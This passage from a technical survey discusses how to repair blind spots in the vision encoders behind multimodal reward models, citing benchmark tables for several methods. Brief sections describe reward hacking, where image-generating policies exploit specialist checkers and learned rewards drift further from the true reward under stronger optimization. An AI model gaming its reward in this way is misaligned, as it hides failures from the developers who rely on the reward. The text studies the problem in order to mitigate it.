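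*Eyes Wide Shut?* tested this idea, under the name Mixture-of-Features, on LLaVA. The researchers first replaced each of CLIP's patch tokens with the mixture

αc + (1 − α)d,

where c comes from CLIP and d from DINOv2, and trained LLaVA in the usual way for each value of α. The table shows the share of MMVP pairs that each version got right and its score on a benchmark of instruction-following.

| Share of DINOv2 | MMVP pairs | Instruction-following |
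|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% | 81.8 |
| 25% | 7.9% | 79.4 |
| 50% | 12.0% | 78.6 |
| 75% | 18.7% | 75.8 |
| 87.5% | 16.5% | 69.3 |
| 100% | 13.4% | 68.5 |

Adding the vectors can lose information, because a change in c can cancel a change in d. A second version kept both sets of tokens and alternated them in their original spatial order. It got 16.7% of the pairs right and scored 82.8 on instruction-following, so the trade-off disappeared. It used 512 tokens per picture instead of 256, but the extra tokens alone do not explain the gain, since plain LLaVA with larger pictures and 576 tokens got only 6.0% of the pairs right.

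These MMVP scores are all below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures in a pair gets no credit for that pair, so its score can rise towards 25% just by answering more randomly. The test with the stronger LLaVA-1.5 avoids most of this problem, but the gain there was small. Interleaving raised the score from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs out of 150, while the instruction-following score fell from 84.7 to 82.7.

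Later work also suggests that extra encoders often add little. *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* (2025) reports that the encoders in such models overlap heavily, and more so as the language model grows. In one test, the researchers kept the output of a single encoder and replaced the others' features with their mean, and performance stayed close to that of the full model. These results come from general benchmarks, so a second encoder could still matter for a rare harm that only it represents. But encoders trained on similar web images may well share blind spots, so a developer should run the minimal-pair test on the second encoder before adding it.

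### An outside checker

Specialist models can supply what a general encoder lacks. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SpatialReward*, built a reward for image generators on this principle. For the prompt "two red cups to the left of a plate", it works in three steps:

1. A fine-tuned language model turns the prompt into constraints, such as two cups, both red, left of a plate. It also lists what the picture should not show.
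2. Specialist models check the constraints one at a time. An object detector finds and counts the objects, and other models estimate which way they face, rank them by depth and read any text.
3. Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, receives the objects' locations and the results of the checks. It reasons in writing about whether the required relation holds and gives a score. The reward adds the scores for wanted relations and subtracts those for unwanted ones.

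The number check gives a score of exp(−|n − n*|), where n is the number of objects detected and n* is the number requested. If the prompt specifies six turtles and the picture shows eight, the score is e⁻², or about 0.14, even if the word "six" is written above them. The color check still uses CLIP, but on a crop of one object. This largely avoids CLIP's problem with binding colors to objects, because the crop has only one main object.

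Zhou and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 separately on each of several rewards, with the same prompts and settings. PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, and the Qwen2.5-VL column is for that model used as a judge without the specialist checks. The first three rows of the table are from GenEval, and the rest are from the researchers' own benchmark.

| Category | Before training | Qwen2.5-VL | PickScore | UnifiedReward | SpatialReward |
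|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Counting | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Binding colors to objects | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Complex spatial relations | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Depth relations | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Orientation | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

The overall GenEval score fell from 95.2% to 70.3% without the specialist models, but by only one point without the written reasoning.

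The scores probably overstate how well the method works, because both benchmarks also use detectors or other specialist models to grade the pictures. In a more independent comparison with human labels on 500 pictures, SpatialReward agreed with people 79% of the time, against 68% for CLIP's similarity score. But those pictures came from GPT-4o, whereas a generator trained on SpatialReward could learn to produce the kinds of picture that SpatialReward misjudges.

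Even with SpatialReward, objects faced the wrong way in about three quarters of the orientation tests. More importantly for safety, its constraints come from the prompt, so it doesn't check for harms that aren't in the prompt. A robot's reward built this way could check that the mug is left of the plate but miss a scratch on the table.

A policy can exploit a specialist checker too. *GARDO* (2025) describes image generators trained on the output of a text-reading model, which raised that score but lowered picture quality. Developers can respond by adding more checks. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) adds one for unrequested garbled text, which some reward models encourage. To catch gradual drift, such as a shift towards photorealism, it compares each picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt. ArtifactReward,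 the added question about unrealistic artifacts, is another such check, and like the others it targets a failure that someone has already noticed.

### Retraining the encoder

Retraining can make an encoder keep detail that it used to drop, provided the detail is in the pixels it receives. One approach uses an image generator as the teacher. In *un²CLIP*, the generator makes pictures from CLIP embeddings and its weights stay fixed, while training adjusts the encoder E to raise

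E[log p(x | E(x))],

the average log-probability that the generator assigns to the original picture x. (The outer E is an average over pictures.) This directly penalizes merging. If two equally common pictures share an embedding, even a perfect generator can only split its probability between them, which adds log 2 to the loss for each. The contrastive loss imposes a similar penalty only when both pictures' captions happen to be in the same batch.

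*GenHancer* (Ma, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that better reconstructions do not always produce a better encoder. The encoder improved most when the generator received only the token that CLIP uses for its pooled embedding. When the generator also received even 10% of the patch tokens, the reconstructions improved but the encoder gained much less, presumably because the patches made reconstruction too easy. A generator with 1.3 billion parameters worked nearly as well as one with 11.9 billion, and training was about ten times as fast.

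GenHancer raised the number of MMVP-VLM pairs that OpenAI's CLIP matched correctly from 26 to 43 out of 135. Each visual pattern has 15 pairs. Correct matches rose from 2 to 6 for viewpoint, from 3 to 7 for structure and from 8 to 11 for color, but stayed at 2 for orientation and 3 for counting, and fell from 2 to 1 for position. With so few pairs, a change of one or two means little, but there is no sign that the method repaired position. The benchmark matches images to captions by similarity, so the new embeddings may contain information that the unchanged text encoder does not match. When Ma and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 with the new encoder, its MMVP score rose from 24.7% to 30.7%, about nine more pairs.

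### Forgetting

An encoder can lose old abilities while it gains new ones. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected results for several methods on the same CLIP model and added their own method, ComCLIP. The second column of the table gives the share of MMVP-VLM pairs matched correctly. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with class names as the prompts.

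| Method | MMVP-VLM | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| un²CLIP | 19.3% → 32.6% | 75.5% → 62.4% |
| GenHancer | 19.3% → 31.9% | 75.5% → 75.6% |
| ComCLIP | 17.8% → 24.2% | 75.5% → 76.1% |

The GenHancer figure is disputed. When un²CLIP tested the published GenHancer weights, it measured 40.2% on ImageNet, and Wang and colleagues could not resolve the disagreement. A developer should therefore test a retrained encoder directly on everything the old reward could detect.

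Wang and colleagues also identify one avoidable cause of forgetting. When developers retrain CLIP with its original contrastive loss, the gradient on a wrong caption is at most

(1/τ) exp(−Δ/τ),

where Δ is the amount by which the right caption already outscores it and τ is the temperature. For an easy case with Δ = 0.1, this limit is about 3.4 at τ = 0.07, the temperature at which CLIP's original training began, and about 0.005 at τ = 0.01. For a hard case with Δ = 0.01, it is about 12 and 37. The lower temperature thus leaves easy cases almost alone and concentrates training on the hard ones. In the experiments, average accuracy on 12 classification datasets fell from 61.8% to 57.9% at the higher temperature and rose to 62.9% at the lower one.

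Retraining changes an encoder's embeddings even if the encoder forgets nothing. The developer must then recompute any stored embeddings and usually refit every head, because a harm that an old head detected may now lie in a different direction.

### Finer pictures and new encoders

If a harmful detail was lost when a picture was shrunk, the encoder needs a larger picture. Yang, Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *SigLIP-HD by Fine-to-Coarse Supervision*, measured the benefit of larger pictures with SigLIP 2. Adding a version of each picture at twice the resolution raised a language model's accuracy on questions about scanned documents from 32.2% to 37.0%. The larger version also increased the number of passes through the encoder from one to five, because it has to be cut into four tiles.

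Yang and colleagues trained SigLIP-HD to get the same benefit without the extra passes. It is a copy of the encoder trained to produce, from the 512-pixel picture alone, the averaged features that the original produces from both sizes. Accuracy on the documents rose to 34.7%, about half the gain from the two-size version. The average over 13 benchmarks rose from 55.8 to 57.4, compared with 57.7 for the two-size version.

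Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot restore pixels lost when an image is shrunk. If a harmful and a harmless scene look identical after shrinking, the encoder must give both the same features, and the training loss favors the features of the more common scene. A rare danger in small print could then get an embedding that looks sharp and harmless.

SigLIP-HD is also evidence that an encoder's quality can matter more than whether it is frozen. Unfreezing the original encoder while training the language model raised the average score by 0.3 points with one set of training data and 1.1 with another. Replacing the original encoder with a frozen SigLIP-HD raised the average by 1.6 and 1.3 points, respectively.

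The most demanding option is to train a new encoder. *FineViT* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one from scratch in three stages. The encoder first learned to predict hidden parts of 1.8 billion pictures, then to match pictures with detailed machine-written captions, and finally to answer questions with a language model, using more than 450 million descriptions of individual regions. On tasks involving text, counting and location, it scored 11.3 points higher than SigLIP 2 when paired with a small language model and 6.3 points higher with a larger one. The two scored about the same on general questions.

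The results after each stage support the view that matching captions does little to preserve position. The score on a test of locating a described object fell from 77.9 to 72.9 after the caption-matching stage, then rose to 83.7 after the stage with region descriptions. The counting score on one benchmark rose from 72.1 to 90.8 in that last stage. In a separate comparison, unfreezing FineViT while training a language model helped most on tasks that depend on fine detail, and a frozen encoder was good enough for general tasks.

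### Preference training that reaches the encoder

Developers can also unfreeze the encoder and train it on preference pairs. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT*, did this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry loss with

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)]

as the reward. The experiment therefore comes close to training a reward model whose encoder is free to change. In one pair, the preferred response describes a set of curtains as having a floral pattern and the rejected one describes them as white. To rank such pairs correctly on new pictures, the network has to represent the pattern.

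Song and colleagues compared DPO with ordinary fine-tuning, which only raises the probability of the preferred responses. With 20,000 examples for each method and the second smallest of four SigLIP 2 encoders, the model trained with DPO scored 4.2 points higher on questions about text and charts and 2.4 points higher on questions that depend on visual detail. They also detached the encoders and trained linear probes on them to recognize objects. The encoders trained with DPO scored up to about two points higher, so the improvement was partly in the encoder. Training took 18 hours on eight H100 processors. A SigLIP 2 encoder improved this way outperformed a larger SigLIP 2 encoder when used in a language model.

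As with a new head, this helps only with distinctions that decide some of the training pairs.

### Do fine-tuned rewards hold up better under optimization?

None of these papers trains the same policy on both a frozen and a fine-tuned version of one reward model. Li and colleagues measured their 11-point gain from unfreezing on fixed pairs, and accuracy on fixed pairs did not predict the best reward in Xie and colleagues' experiments.

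The closest evidence is Zhou and colleagues' comparison of rewards. Training on UnifiedReward, a fine-tuned multimodal model, raised the position score to 0.81, while training on Qwen2.5-VL without adaptation lowered it to 0.24. But Qwen2.5-VL had not been trained as a reward model, so the comparison does not separate the effects of preference data and a different backbone. A fair test would also fit a head to the frozen model with the same data. Fine-tuning on preferences does not always repair the blind spot. With PickScore, a version of CLIP fine-tuned this way, the position score reached only 0.31. HPS, another fine-tuned CLIP, was close to chance on the artifacts that Hong and colleagues studied.

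A richer encoder can also give a policy more reward error to exploit. If the head's weights differ from the ideal ones by a vector e, the error in the reward for an embedding h is e · h, which is at most ‖e‖ when h has length 1. If each of m weights has an independent error of typical size s, ‖e‖ is about s√m, so going from 512 to 2,048 weights with s unchanged roughly doubles the largest possible error. More training pairs would reduce s, and the policy may be unable to produce an output with the worst-case embedding. If annotators disagree about the added detail, it can also raise the agreement cost that Dong and colleagues describe.

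*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work showing that the gap between a learned reward and the true one grows predictably as optimization gets stronger. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows that growth, but each round helps less than the one before.

### The repairs compared

The measured gains below come from different tests, so their sizes are not comparable. Most come from perception benchmarks, and only the outside checker's gain comes from training a policy on the repaired reward.

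| Repair | Failure it addresses | Measured gain | Main cost | What stays undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New head or readout | Information present but unread | Left/right accuracy from 50% to 90% | Labelled pairs or a hand-made rule | Anything missing from the encoder's output |
| Second encoder, interleaved | Distinctions that only the other encoder keeps | MMVP from 24.7% to 28.0% | A second encoder to run, and retraining of the language model | Whatever both encoders miss |
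| Outside checker (SpatialReward) | Properties that a specialist model can verify | Position score from 0.28 to 0.98 | Several models to run per picture | Harms outside the list of checks |
| Larger pictures | Detail erased by shrinking | Document questions from 32.2% to 37.0% | Five encoder passes instead of one | Detail that the camera did not record |
| Training on finer features (SigLIP-HD) | Detail that is faint but still in the small picture | Benchmark average from 55.8 to 57.4 | 34 hours on 32 A100 processors | Detail erased by shrinking |
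| Retraining with a generator (GenHancer) | Visual detail that the encoder drops | MMVP-VLM from 19.3% to 31.9% | Refitted heads and possible forgetting | Position and orientation, on present evidence |
| Preference training of the encoder (DPO) | Distinctions that decide preferences | 2.4 points over ordinary fine-tuning on visual detail | 18 hours on eight H100 processors | Distinctions on which no pair depends |
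| New encoder (FineViT) | Weak text reading, counting and location | 6.3 to 11.3 points over SigLIP 2 | Training on billions of examples | Probably what the captions and region descriptions leave out |
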